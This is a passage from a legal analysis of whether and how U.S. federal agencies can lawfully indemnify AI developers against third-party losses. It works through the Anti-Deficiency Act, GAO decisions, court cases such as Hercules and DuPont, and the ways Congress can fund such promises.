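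The capped clauses were lawful only if the CFTC had enough money to cover the maximum when it signed. GAO based this conclusion on the recording statute, section 1501 of title 31, which governs when an agency must record an obligation. It decided that if an agency does not control how much it will eventually owe, a capped promise creates an obligation for the full maximum at signing, and the agency must record that amount immediately. The agency can adjust the figure later as the actual cost becomes clear.

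GAO had already moved in this direction in its AmeriCorps decision and in a 2014 decision on military bonuses. The Defense Department had been recording the bonuses when it paid them. GAO decided that the department should record the full bonus when a service member signed up, because from then on the service member's conduct determined whether it had to pay.

Many older decisions, including the FAA one, had let agencies record less than the maximum or nothing at all. In 1995 GAO considered an Air Force order for cruise missiles with a target price of $231.7 million and a ceiling of $261.9 million. The Air Force had recorded only the target price, as GAO's decisions then allowed, although it could have owed $30.2 million more. In 2018 GAO overturned every earlier decision that conflicted with its new rule.

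Under GAO's approach, an agency fighting a lawsuit generally does not record the judgment it might have to pay, because it has not agreed to pay anything and a court may find that it owes nothing. An indemnity is different because the agency has accepted the risk in writing, so it can't wait for a lawsuit before recording the liability.

The new rule closes the gap in the leased aircraft example, but it makes caps tie up agency funds. An agency that agrees to cover a $3 million plane might save a small insurance premium, but it has to set aside the full $3 million. If the money comes from a one-year appropriation and the plane returns undamaged after that year ends, the agency can no longer use the money for new commitments.

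In footnote 22, GAO considered clauses like the one in the Olympics contract. An agency that promises to pay up to whatever its appropriation contains could owe the entire appropriation, so it would have to record all of it at signing. This would usually leave the agency with nothing to operate on, which GAO called "untenable as a practical matter." GAO concluded that agencies may not make such agreements. The footnote cites both the 1975 decision and the Park Police decision, so GAO no longer accepts the limiting words even as a temporary measure.

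The word "usually" may allow a narrow exception. If Congress gave an agency a separate $800 million account only for AI indemnities, recording the whole account at the first signing would not stop any other work. The agency could then promise a developer whatever the account contained. GAO did not discuss such a case, and the exception would help only an agency that already had support from Congress.

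### Wording that agencies still use

In March 2026, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main set of federal procurement rules, still contained an indemnity clause with the same title as the unlimited clause that GAO rejected in its 1983 decision. Under the current version, *Insurance-Liability to Third Persons* (1996), the government reimburses a contractor for uninsured deaths, injuries and property damage that arise from its work on the contract, but payment is now "subject to the availability of appropriated funds at the time a contingency occurs." The clause excludes harm that results from willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 28*, its version of the rules under the current overhaul, still directs contracting officers to insert the clause.

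This clause is hard to reconcile with GAO's 2018 opinion because it sets no maximum for third-party claims. By GAO's reasoning, an agency that signed it would have to record an obligation for everything left in the relevant appropriation, which it could not do for multiple contracts. The clause also covers harm caused by the contractor's own negligence, and OLC rejected such coverage in 1984. GAO did not discuss the current version of the clause in 2018.

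The Energy Department's procurement rules contain similar wording. *General Contract Authority Indemnity* states that the department may use its general contracting power to indemnify contractors, provided that the indemnity is expressly subject to available appropriations. The Atomic Energy Commission used such indemnities before Congress created a statutory one for nuclear accidents, and some Energy Department contracts still contain them. The department now reserves this power mainly for nuclear risks that the statute does not cover and for uninsured nonnuclear risks. The agency head or a designee reviews each request.

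Part of this policy can fit the 2018 opinion. For nonnuclear risks under a fixed-price contract, the department's indemnity should normally be capped at the amount of insurance the contractor usually carries or, if the risk is unusual for the contractor, the amount it would reasonably have bought. The department could lawfully give such an indemnity if it recorded the cap at signing and had the money. But the rule allows exceptions and sets no comparable cap for nuclear risks. Footnote 22 would rule out an indemnity limited only by the department's available funds.

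Agencies may have kept this wording because nobody revised it after 2018, or because they don't consider themselves bound by GAO. But an uncapped version would fail under OLC's view too, since OLC also required a limit on the amount. An AI developer that received either clause would be safer with a dollar figure in the contract and evidence that the agency had recorded it.

### A $5 billion request to an agency with $800 million

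Suppose an agency has $800 million in uncommitted funds and wants an AI developer to build a system for it. The developer asks for $5 billion of protection against third-party claims, and no statute authorizes an indemnity. The table applies GAO's 2018 rules to five versions of the deal, assuming each is a proper use of the appropriation. The $100 million insurance premium is invented for the example.

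| Version | Amount to record at signing | Lawful? | Developer's protection against a $5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity with no cap | No figure exists | No | None it can rely on |
| Indemnity capped at $5 billion | $5 billion | No | None it can rely on |
| Indemnity capped at $500 million | $500 million | Yes | $500 million |
| Indemnity limited to funds available at the time of loss | $800 million | No | None it can rely on |
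| Insurance policy for $5 billion | $100 million premium | Yes | Up to $5 billion from the insurer |

The $5 billion cap makes the agency's maximum liability definite, but that amount is $4.2 billion more than the agency has. Agreeing to ask Congress for the difference after a disaster would not solve this, because GAO would treat that agreement as the same coercive deficiency it found in the Stormfury proposals.

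The $500 million cap would leave the agency with $300 million for everything else, including the system it wanted to buy. The developer would still bear 90 percent of a $5 billion loss. If the money came from a one-year appropriation, the agency could not use it to pay a judgment eight years after signing, because of the five-year limit on paying old commitments. To satisfy OLC as well, the contract would need to limit payment to available funds, disclaim any promise of more, and exclude losses from the developer's own negligence.

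The agency could also keep an option to raise the cap if Congress gave it more money. This should not add to the obligation at signing, since the agency would be free to leave the cap unchanged. For the same reason, the developer could not count on the increase.

Before 2018 the agency might have signed the funds-available version and recorded nothing until a disaster happened. The developer might have collected the full $800 million, or 16 percent of its loss, if the disaster happened in October, at the start of the fiscal year, but it would have collected less than 1 percent if the disaster happened in September, with $40 million remaining.

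Insurance gives the developer far more protection per dollar the agency commits. In many contracts, the government already reimburses contractors for the reasonable cost of insurance that the agency requires or approves, to the extent that the cost is allocable to the contract, under the liability clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The agency would have a much weaker case for paying to insure the developer's consumer products, which have little to do with the system it is buying.

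The developer would also have to find insurers willing to cover $5 billion in losses from an AI catastrophe. If insurers would sell only $1 billion of cover, the agency could add its $500 million indemnity, provided it had enough money for both the premium and the full $500 million. The developer would still bear the remaining $3.5 billion.

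## What courts do when an indemnified company sues

If an agency promises to cover a company's losses and then refuses to pay, the company has to sue the United States. No one can sue the federal government without its consent, a rule known as sovereign immunity. Congress has consented to most contract claims in the Tucker Act (28 U.S.C. § 1491), and claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized trial court in Washington. *Contractual Indemnification by the Federal Government* (O'Connell 2014) explains that a company suing on an indemnity must show both that the government has consented to the suit and that the Anti-Deficiency Act does not bar the promise. The Tucker Act usually provides the consent, so most of these cases depend on whether the Anti-Deficiency Act bars the promise.

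The Tucker Act applies to any "express or implied" contract, but it covers implied contracts only if they are implied in fact. This means the two sides actually agreed, even if they wrote nothing down and a court has to infer the agreement from their conduct. The Act does not cover contracts implied in law, which are duties a court imposes because justice seems to require them, such as a duty to return money obtained by fraud. The parties must also have actually agreed to each important term, so a company with a valid supply contract still has to show that the government agreed to the indemnity.

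### The Agent Orange manufacturers

The leading case on unwritten indemnities is the Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). Between 1964 and 1968, the military bought the herbicide Agent Orange from several chemical manufacturers and sprayed it in Vietnam to destroy crops and the enemy's cover. The military prescribed the formula and told the manufacturers to identify the drums only by a three-inch orange band. It ordered the herbicide under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to give defense work priority. The contracts were fixed-price and had no indemnity clause.

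In the late 1970s veterans began suing nine manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a toxic by-product in the herbicide. In May 1984, hours before trial, the manufacturers settled for $180 million. Hercules contributed about $18.8 million and the Wm. T. Thompson Company about $3.1 million. The two companies had also spent more than $9 million on their defense.

The companies might have won if they had gone to trial. Nearly 300 plaintiffs had left the class action to pursue their own claims, and they lost because of the government contractor defense, which protects a company that follows the government's specifications and warns it of any danger that only the company knows about. But the law was unsettled in 1984. One judge had accepted the defense before trial, his successor had withdrawn that ruling, and the Supreme Court did not adopt the defense until 1988.

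After Hercules and Thompson failed to recover their costs from the government under tort law, they sued for breach of contract. They argued that by dictating the specifications, the government had guaranteed that the product would not expose them to lawsuits. They relied on *United States v. Spearin* (1918), in which a builder followed the government's plans for a dry dock and a relocated sewer broke and flooded the site. The Court had held that the builder was not responsible for defects in the plans. In *Hercules*, the Court ruled that the government's guarantee means only that a contractor who follows the specifications will be able to do the job, and does not cover later lawsuits by outsiders.

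Thompson also argued that the government had tacitly agreed to indemnify it. It said the government had ordered it to produce Agent Orange under threat of civil and criminal fines, knew more than Thompson did about the hazards, and had to some extent taken over its plant. The Court assumed these claims were true but still found no agreement. It treated the Anti-Deficiency Act as "strong evidence" that no contracting officer would have promised an open-ended indemnity. Officers presumably know that they may not commit money Congress has not provided, and ordinarily no appropriation covers a contractor's payments to injured third parties. Thompson replied that the Act did not apply to inferred promises, but the Court had rejected that distinction in 1921.

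The Court found more evidence in the statutes that do allow indemnities, including Public Law 85-804 for defense contractors and the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Congress would not have needed such detailed schemes if an indemnity could arise from the circumstances of a contract. Thompson pointed to section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which provides that no one shall be liable for damages resulting from compliance with an order under that Act. The Court held that this section gives a company a defense when someone sues it but does not entitle the company to reimbursement if the defense fails.

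Both companies' last argument was "simple fairness." The Court noted that the veterans themselves could not sue the government for their injuries, which made it harder to argue that the government should pay the manufacturers. In any case, the Tucker Act gave the Court no power to hear a claim based only on fairness.

Later courts have cited *Hercules* for more than it decided. The Supreme Court held, six to two, that neither company had a warranty covering third-party claims and that Thompson had no implied indemnity. It did not have to decide whether a written, unlimited indemnity is void, because none of the contracts contained one. In a footnote, it said it was not suggesting that every indemnity violates the Act, and that the Act bars even a capped one without an appropriation for it. It also left open which lawsuits section 707 blocks. In *Insurance Company of North America v. District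 of Columbia* (2008), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals nevertheless cited *Hercules* for the rule that an agency may not agree to an open-ended indemnity for third-party liability. That rule fits the Supreme Court's reasoning, but the Supreme Court had used the Act only as evidence of what an officer would have agreed to.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, would have sent the case back to the lower courts for more evidence. A company that does not know about a danger can't raise its price to cover it. Breyer thought the government might well have accepted the risk if it knew about the danger, forced the company to make the product anyway, and forbade labels that might have made the product safer to use. According to the companies, the government had let soldiers use the empty containers for showers and barbecues.

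Breyer also doubted the majority's account of what an officer would have done in the 1960s. The detailed procedures for defense indemnities did not yet exist in 1964, so a tacit promise would not have bypassed them. As for the Anti-Deficiency Act, GAO's 1943 decision on the Maritime Commission had accepted an indemnity limited to what private insurance would have paid. Breyer argued that the companies needed only this kind of implied promise, which would have cost the government about as much as the premiums it saved.

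The cap is the weakest part of the dissent, because nobody had worked out an insurance limit when the parties signed. The facts were also less favorable to the companies than Breyer had to assume at that stage. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States* (1995), the larger manufacturers had learned a good deal about dioxin's possible hazards. Hercules changed its production methods to eliminate dioxin after Dow Chemical called a meeting in 1966, and no one told the government about the meeting. Breyer's procedural argument was stronger. What two parties tacitly agreed to is usually a question of fact, but the majority answered it mainly from statutes and GAO decisions. The majority replied that the earlier lawsuits had already produced thousands of documents, so new evidence was unlikely to turn up after thirty years.

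If the government used the Defense Production Act to make an AI developer supply a model, the developer would be in much the same position as Thompson. It could not assume that the order came with an indemnity, even if officials had dictated how the model should work and kept its intended uses secret. Section 707 might protect it from some lawsuits, but it would have to pay any judgment against it. To be reimbursed, it would need a written promise of indemnity authorized by statute.

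### Promises in writing

Before *Hercules*, courts had mostly dealt with companies that wanted to add an indemnity to a contract that lacked one. In *California-Pacific Utilities v. United States* (1971), a utility asked the Court of Claims, the predecessor of today's trial court, to rewrite its contract to include an indemnity so that it could recover money its insurer had paid to settle a claim. The court refused because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids an indemnity without an express and adequate appropriation to pay it. The utility had also failed to prove that both sides had meant to include an indemnity and left it out by mistake.

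*E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States*, decided by the Court of Federal Claims in 2002, concerned an explicit government indemnity. In November 1940 the government hired DuPont to build and run a plant in Morgantown, West Virginia, that made chemicals for munitions. The government agreed to hold DuPont harmless against any loss "of any kind whatsoever" from the work, unless the company's officers or the plant's top managers had failed to act in good faith or with their usual care. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the site for cleanup under CERCLA, a 1980 law that can make past operators of a polluted site pay to clean it up. DuPont spent $1,322,334.83 on lawyers and consultants and asked the government to reimburse it.

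Judge James Turner found that both sides had understood the clause to put nearly all the risk on the government, and that it was broad enough to cover a kind of liability that did not exist in 1940. He still held the clause void. He concluded that a written promise should fare no better than the implied ones in earlier cases, because GAO had rejected written, unlimited indemnities in 1928 and 1955.

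DuPont argued that the First War Powers Act of December 1941 had authorized the clause. This statute let the President exempt war agencies from the ordinary laws on contracts. Turner answered that President Roosevelt, in Executive Order 9001, had delegated that power only "within the limits of the amounts appropriated." The Attorney General had concluded in 1942 that the statute and the order allowed unlimited indemnities, but Turner agreed with an earlier judge that officials' honest mistake could not make such a promise valid.

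DuPont did not challenge Turner's reading of the Anti-Deficiency Act on appeal, though O'Connell argues against it. He contends that GAO should never have applied the Act to indemnities, because the Act concerns definite liabilities and an indemnity creates only a possible one. But he thinks a change is very unlikely after so many decisions and might even do harm. His reading would also let an agency promise any sum, as long as payment depended on an accident.

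DuPont won its appeal in *E.I. Du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004) because of a second statute, which Turner had not discussed. The Federal Circuit said it did not question his reasoning about the Anti-Deficiency Act. It relied instead on the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, which Congress had passed to wind up war contracts quickly and fairly. The 1944 Act let agencies make settlement contracts "notwithstanding any provisions of law" other than its own, and indemnify contractors against "any claims by any person" in connection with a settlement.

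The government ended DuPont's contract in 1946 with a supplement that released most rights on both sides but preserved "covenants of indemnity." The Federal Circuit held that the government ratified its 1940 promise by signing the supplement, and that by then it had authority to do so. Neither side could find the supplement, so Turner worked out its terms from standard forms, a contracting officer's letter and similar agreements with other companies. DuPont might easily have lost because the document was missing, so companies with long-lived indemnities have good reason to keep the paperwork.

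The court also concluded that the Defense Department could pay these claims from its modern appropriations. The 1944 Act let agencies pay them from later appropriations for "war production or war procurement," and the court rejected the government's argument that "war" meant only the Second World War.

Later in 2004, the Federal Circuit applied the same statute in *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, which concerned the Willow Run plant in Michigan, where Ford had built B-24 bombers. The government had agreed to reimburse Ford for property damage arising from the work, and the 1946 termination agreement preserved claims that Ford did not yet know about. Ford said it had spent almost $7.2 million defending and paying a cleanup claim. The government no longer pressed the Anti-Deficiency Act on appeal, and the court treated *DuPont* as having settled the point. One judge dissented, but only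 because he thought the contract's wording did not cover cleanup costs.

In *Shell Oil Company v. United States* (2014), the Federal Circuit relied on the First War Powers Act, which DuPont had invoked unsuccessfully at trial. In 1942 and 1943, four oil companies agreed to supply aviation fuel to the government-owned Defense Supplies Corporation. They accepted an estimated profit of 6 to 7 percent, and the corporation promised to pay "any new or additional taxes, fees, or charges" that the law imposed on them because they made the fuel. The companies dumped acid waste at a site in Fullerton, California, and in the 1990s courts held them liable for the cleanup. Over a dissent, the Federal Circuit read "charges" to include the cleanup costs.

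The court then traced the authority for this promise from Congress to the corporation. Congress had given the President the power to set aside the Anti-Deficiency Act for war contracts. In January 1942, Executive Order 9024 invoked the President's authority under the "statutes of the United States" and put the chairman of the War Production Board in charge of war procurement, including contracting. On February 13, a letter from the chairman let the corporation settle most of the terms of the fuel contracts. The court held that the order and the letter together authorized the promise, although neither the order nor the quoted part of the letter mentioned indemnities or the Anti-Deficiency Act. The court therefore did not need to rely on Executive Order 9001, which was limited to appropriated amounts.

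This was a generous reading, because two of the contracts, with Texaco and ARCO, were older than the chairman's letter, and the court did not explain how the letter could have authorized them. The companies also argued that the Anti-Deficiency Act did not apply to the corporation at all, because it had funded itself from borrowing and earnings. That argument might have avoided the problem, but the Federal Circuit declined to consider it because the companies had not raised it at trial.

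The companies in all three cases won the right to recover because one of two Second World War statutes had set aside other laws on contracts. An AI developer would need a current statute. Neither the First War Powers Act nor the order in *Shell Oil* mentioned indemnities, so the developer could cite these decisions to argue that a statute with similarly broad wording authorized the indemnity it was promised. But it would have to show that the official who signed had been delegated the power, and that the President had not limited that power when delegating it.

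When Congress has clearly authorized an indemnity, the parties argue about what it covers. In March 2026 the Justice Department (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review *Cotter v. United States*, a 2025 Federal Circuit decision on whether a nuclear indemnity covers a later buyer's mishandling of the material.

### Reliance and fairness

Private companies that relied on an otherwise defective promise can sometimes enforce it under estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has acted on it. Estoppel rarely works against the government when money is at stake. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local agents of a federal insurer told farmers that their wheat was insurable when the regulations excluded most of it. The Supreme Court refused to make the insurer pay after the crop failed, because the farmers bore the risk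 that the agents lacked authority. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*, the 1990 case about mistaken benefits advice, the Court added a constitutional reason, the Appropriations Clause.

The District of Columbia case shows how strict these rules are. In 1987 the District ended a contract for construction at Union Station, and an insurer that had guaranteed the contractor's performance paid the District $12,869,460. The District promised to return the money with interest if it had been wrong to end the contract, and to reimburse all the insurer's reasonable costs. A contract appeals board decided that the District had been wrong. The District accepted that it owed the original payment but refused to pay the insurer's bill of about $17.4 million for costs.

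The agreement stated that both parties were "fully authorized" to sign it. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that the insurer could not reasonably have relied on this statement, because the law presumes that anyone who contracts with the government knows the limits of its officials' authority. The insurer also asked the court to rewrite the promise so that the District would pay only from whatever remained of the $40 million Congress had provided for the project. A federal judge had let the Union Pacific railroad seek a similar change in a 2002 case, but the D.C. court refused because the parties had written what they meant, and because GAO by then objected to indemnities limited only by the remaining balance.

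The insurer also pointed out that the District had a separate appropriation for paying judgments. The court answered that this money was for people who had won a judgment on a valid claim, so the insurer first had to show that its claim was valid. An AI developer would face the same problem if it argued that the federal Judgment Fund could support an unauthorized promise.

A company that loses in court can still ask Congress to pay. Judge Turner was so uneasy about ruling against DuPont that he suggested a congressional reference case, under sections 1492 and 2509 of title 28. In such a case, either house of Congress sends a bill for the company's relief to the Court of Federal Claims. Judges there hear the evidence and report whether the company has a legal claim, a claim based on fairness, or neither, and how much it should receive. Congress then decides whether to pay.

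This procedure lets a company make the fairness arguments that the Tucker Act excludes, and DuPont would have had a good case. But the judges' report is only advice. One house of Congress must refer the bill to the judges, and Congress must then pass a law to pay the company. After an AI catastrophe, a developer would be asking Congress for money while its victims were probably doing the same.

### What a large appropriation can and cannot do

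The best argument for enforcing an unlimited indemnity without a special statute comes from two Supreme Court decisions about contracts with Indian tribes. Under a 1975 law, tribes can take over federal services such as policing and schools, and the government must pay their full overhead costs, "subject to the availability of appropriations." In *Cherokee Nation v. Leavitt* (2005), tribes claimed $3.4 million and $3.5 million from the Indian Health Service. Congress had given the agency well over $1 billion a year, but the agency said it needed the money for other things. The Court ordered it to pay because Congress had appropriated enough to cover the contracts and had not restricted the money to other uses.

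The Supreme Court's *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012) went further. This time Congress had limited total spending on overhead, for example to $120,229,000 for the Bureau of Indian Affairs in fiscal year 2000. Between 1994 and 2001 the money covered only 77 to 92 percent of what the tribes were due in total, so the government paid each tribe a share. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government owed every tribe the full amount, because each year's appropriation was large enough to pay any one of them.

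The Court relied on *Ferris v. United States* (1892), in which Congress had provided $45,000 to improve the Delaware River. The government hired Ferris to dredge it for $37,000, then spent $17,000 of the appropriation on other improvements and ran out of money halfway through his work. Ferris was still entitled to recover for the rest of his contract. A contractor can look up the size of an appropriation but cannot be expected to track how the agency spends it.

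Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, pointed to a provision under which the government did not have to reduce one tribe's funding to make money available to another. He concluded that money already paid to some tribes was no longer "available" to the rest. The majority thought this provision only gave the agency discretion over how to divide the money.

The government had warned that the ruling could cause officials to violate the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Supreme Court answered, quoting an 1883 decision, that the Act's requirements "apply to the official" and do not affect the rights of an honest contractor. The tribes could collect from the Judgment Fund, even though the agency had no more money to spend.

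Suppose an agency with an $800 million lump-sum appropriation gives an AI developer an unlimited indemnity, and the developer later owes victims $300 million. The developer would argue that the appropriation easily covers its claim, that it had no duty to monitor the agency's accounts, and that the Act penalizes only the officer who signed. This argument is serious because, if the Act affects only officials, it is hard to see why it should void the agency's promise.

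But each tribe's contract was for an amount that fit within the appropriation, and the tribe could check this without seeing the agency's books. The AI developer can also see the appropriation, and it can see from its own contract that the government's liability could exceed any appropriation. The developer is therefore closer to the contractor in *Sutton v. United States* (1921). Congress had set aside $23,000 for his project, and the Court refused to let him recover more because the law presumed that he knew the limit.

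The tribes also did not have to prove that anyone had authority to sign, because Congress had ordered the government to make the contracts and had given the tribes a right to sue for damages. *Ramah* protects a contractor who has a valid promise from the way an agency later manages its money, but it does not give an officer power to make the promise. The developer would also have to show that the $800 million was available for indemnities, and *Hercules* suggests that an ordinary appropriation is not.

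The insurer in the Union Station case had made a similar argument about the size of the appropriation. Congress had provided $40 million, the insurer wanted about $17.4 million, and nothing in the record showed that the money was gone. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals accepted that some of the costs might have been a proper use of the appropriation. It still held the promise void, because no one could have known when the parties signed whether the money would be enough. The decision came four years before *Ramah* and does not bind federal courts, so a developer could ask a federal court to rule differently. The developer would have to persuade the court that *Ramah*, which did not involve an indemnity, had changed a rule that GAO, the Justice Department and several courts had accepted for years.

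*Ramah* is much more useful to a developer with a capped indemnity. If the same agency had promised to pay no more than $500 million, and this was a proper use of its $800 million appropriation, the developer should be able to recover up to the cap even if the agency had since spent everything on other work. The same should be true if the agency had made the same promise to a second developer. The officer who signed the second contract would have violated the Anti-Deficiency Act, because the two promises total $1 billion. But each promise on its own would fit within the appropriation, as each tribe's contract did, so both developers would have a strong claim to full payment.

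The developers' argument would depend on the contract's wording. A clause making payment "subject to the availability of appropriations" should do little to weaken it, since the tribes' contracts said the same and Congress had appropriated enough. A clause limiting payment to the balance remaining on the day of the loss would probably defeat it, because the developers would have accepted the risk that the agency had already spent the money.

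## How Congress can authorize and fund an indemnity

An AI developer that wants more protection than an agency's own appropriation can support needs an act of Congress. Congress has to let an official promise the indemnity, which the Anti-Deficiency Act otherwise forbids, and provide money for the payments, as the Appropriations Clause requires. It can do one without the other, by letting an agency sign binding indemnities and leaving the funding for later, or by giving an agency a large appropriation without letting it indemnify anyone.

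In an August 1986 letter (B-197742), GAO advised that an indemnity statute should generally contain both a promise and a way to fund it. Senator Alan Simpson had asked how Congress could fund an indemnity while the subcommittee he chaired was considering changes to the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents. According to GAO's summary in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*, the promise can range from a binding guarantee to mere permission to indemnify, and Congress can keep more or less control over payment depending on how it funds the promise.

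GAO's main conclusion was that it is "impossible to maximize both the assurance of payment and congressional flexibility." A company has legal assurance of payment only if Congress gives up its power to refuse to pay after a disaster, either completely or up to a ceiling. GAO's options ranged from a statutory right to payment, backed by a permanent indefinite appropriation, to payment that depended entirely on later appropriations. The options in between were contract authority, several kinds of limited funding, and clauses like the one in the Olympics contract, which limited payment to the money available when a loss occurred.

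The table applies these options to an AI developer with a $5 billion loss, assuming a statute authorizes the promise in each case. The $1 billion fund is invented for the example.

| Funding | Must Congress vote again after the loss? | What the developer can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Right to payment with a permanent indefinite appropriation | No | $5 billion |
| Promise limited to a $1 billion standing fund | No | $1 billion, less any earlier claims |
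| Contract authority, with an appropriation to follow | Yes | $5 billion, possibly after a lawsuit |
| Promise limited to the agency's balance at the time of loss | No | Whatever remains |
| Payment only if Congress later approves it | Yes | Nothing |

Contract authority gives the developer more certainty than its middle position in GAO's range suggests. Congress must still appropriate the money, but the government already owes it by then, so a refusal would mostly delay payment.

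### Contract authority

An agency with contract authority can sign a binding agreement first and ask Congress for the money when payment is due. The nuclear indemnity law, for example, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make contracts "in advance of appropriations" and without regard to the Anti-Deficiency Act. Zech (1986), the Commission's chairman, told Simpson that the Commission's indemnity agreements would have violated the Act without this wording.

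The Commission could make these promises, but it had very little money to keep them. It could not borrow money or use funds that Congress had appropriated for other specific purposes. Using unrestricted funds would have taken money from its regular work, so Zech expected to ask Congress for a special appropriation. He still thought the government would have to pay once the courts had decided the claims. The government could not reduce the amount or refuse certain kinds of damages, and it would need a court's agreement to spread the payments over several years.

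If Congress refused to provide the money, the company could still sue. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court quoted GAO's view that such a refusal "would not defeat the obligation" and that the company would most likely recover in court.

Congress has to word contract authority clearly. Many laws state that certain sums are "authorized to be appropriated," but an agency can't spend or commit money under such a law until Congress appropriates it. Under the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, a member can generally raise a procedural objection to a bill that creates new contract authority unless the bill limits it to amounts set in appropriations acts. Congress can waive this rule.

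Congress usually authorizes indemnities for one group at a time. GAO lists a statute that covers negligence by certain contractors who clean up toxic waste sites, but not their gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Another covers federal employees who lose lawsuits over their work under the tax code.

A statute can also excuse an agency from setting aside the full cap of an indemnity, which GAO's 2018 rules would otherwise require. GAO has long accepted that a specific instruction from Congress can make a reserve unnecessary, as in a 1967 decision on the cost of terminating a contract for supersonic aircraft.

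### The indemnity for works of art

GAO's *Implementation of the Arts and Artifacts Indemnity Act* (1977) describes a simple federal indemnity with a cap. The 1975 Act lets the Federal Council on the Arts and the Humanities cover loss or damage to works of art on exhibition. The Council may pledge the "full faith and credit of the United States," so the promise binds the whole government and does not depend on the Council's budget. The pledge does not itself provide money, which Congress appropriates after officials certify a claim as valid. GAO concluded that these provisions gave the Council the full authority that the Anti-Deficiency Act requires for commitments made before an appropriation.

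The Act originally limited the loss covered by all agreements together to $250 million "at any one time." In the 1970s a lawyer for the National Endowment for the Humanities asked GAO how to apply the limit. GAO answered that an agreement counts toward the limit only while its coverage lasts. Claims that the government had already paid, or was still processing under expired agreements, did not count. The Congressional Budget Office had assumed that an average exhibition would need three months of coverage, so the Council could cover $250 million four times a year, for a total of $1 billion. Congress has since raised the limit into the billions.

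On this reading, the limit does not cap what the government can owe. If a fire destroyed $250 million worth of paintings on the last day of their coverage, the Council could cover another $250 million the next day while the first claims were still pending. The Congressional Budget Office still expected claims to cost less than $1 million a year through fiscal year 1980. Congress could rely on that estimate, but the Anti-Deficiency Act requires an agency acting alone to count the full amount it might owe.

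An AI indemnity law that copied the phrase "at any one time" could cost much more than its stated limit. A museum usually learns quickly that a painting has burned, but harm from an AI system might not be discovered until years after an agreement ended. With a $10 billion limit and one-year agreements, five years of agreements could produce $50 billion in claims. To set a true maximum, Congress would have to cap total payments under all agreements, including expired ones.

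### Standing appropriations

Congress can avoid a vote after a disaster by appropriating the money in advance. A standing appropriation continues until Congress repeals it or it expires under its own terms. If it also sets no dollar amount, the Treasury can pay valid claims of any size without asking Congress again. Congress has funded the government's share of insured terrorism losses this way.

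In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding 7–2, removing most of the constitutional doubt about standing appropriations. The Court held that an appropriation must identify the source of the money and its purpose. An AI indemnity law could do both in one sentence that appropriates money from the Treasury's general fund to pay claims under the agreements the law authorizes.

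Unlike the Bureau's funding, an AI indemnity might have no cap. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented with Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that the majority's test would let Congress allow the executive branch to draw as much as it wanted from an identified source forever. If he was right about the test, an uncapped appropriation for AI indemnities would pass it. The Judgment Fund also has no overall limit.

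A later Congress could repeal a standing appropriation, so the developer would be safer with a signed agreement as well. A repeal would remove the easiest source of payment, but the government would still owe money for losses the agreement covered.

### Fees from the indemnified companies

If Congress wants AI developers to pay for their own indemnity, it would also need to pass a statute letting the agency keep and spend the fees. The miscellaneous receipts statute, 31 U.S.C. § 3302(b), requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury promptly and without deductions. Under the Appropriations Clause, the agency then needs an appropriation to spend it. An agency that charged five developers $20 million a year each would collect $400 million in four years, but without a statute allowing it to keep and spend the fees, it could not use any of that money to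 pay a claim.

This is part of a wider rule that agencies may not add to their appropriations from outside sources without permission from Congress. GAO calls the rule a "crucial complement" to the Anti-Deficiency Act. A limit on an agency's spending would have little effect if the agency could raise more money by charging the companies it dealt with.

Congress can make an exception by creating a revolving fund, an account that collects a program's fees and from which the agency can spend them on that program without a yearly appropriation. The law must authorize both the deposits and the spending. If it credits the fees to a named account but leaves the spending to yearly appropriations acts, the account may hold hundreds of millions of dollars that the agency cannot use.

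Even with a revolving fund, the agency could promise only what the account held, because the Anti-Deficiency Act's limit applies to any "appropriation or fund." If the account held $400 million, the agency could promise the five developers no more than $400 million in total, without counting the fees it expected next year.

Congress could relax this limit too. The law on the Information Technology Fund let GSA sign multiyear contracts once it had enough money for the first year and for any cancellation or termination costs. Congress could give an AI indemnity fund contract authority beyond its balance, but the fund would then need another source of money, such as authority to borrow from the Treasury, to cover a disaster in its early years.

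Charging a fee does not make an unauthorized indemnity valid. A developer that had paid premiums for years under one would have a sympathetic case, but it would probably have a stronger claim to a refund of the premiums than to coverage.

### The health insurers and the missing appropriation

*Maine Community* shows what happens when Congress makes a promise itself and does not fund it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online markets in which health insurers had to accept every applicant and could not charge sick people more. Insurers had little reliable data on what these customers would cost, so section 1342 of the Act had the government share their unexpected profits and losses from 2014 through 2016. A plan bore the first 3 percentage points of unexpected loss. The government covered half of the next 5 points and 80 percent of anything beyond that, so it owed 4.1 points to a plan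 that lost 10 points more than expected. Plans with unexpected profits paid the government on the same scale.

The statute provided that the government "shall pay" the unprofitable plans, but Congress neither appropriated money for these payments nor capped them. For 2014, profitable plans owed $362 million and the government owed unprofitable plans $2.87 billion. Over three years the shortfall exceeded $12 billion. Each year Congress also attached a restriction, called a rider, to a spending bill to bar the agency running the program from using that bill's money for the payments. The agency still kept acknowledging that the government owed the full amount.

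Four insurers sued in the Court of Federal Claims, and only one won. The Federal Circuit then ruled against all four because it thought the riders had suspended the debt. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1.

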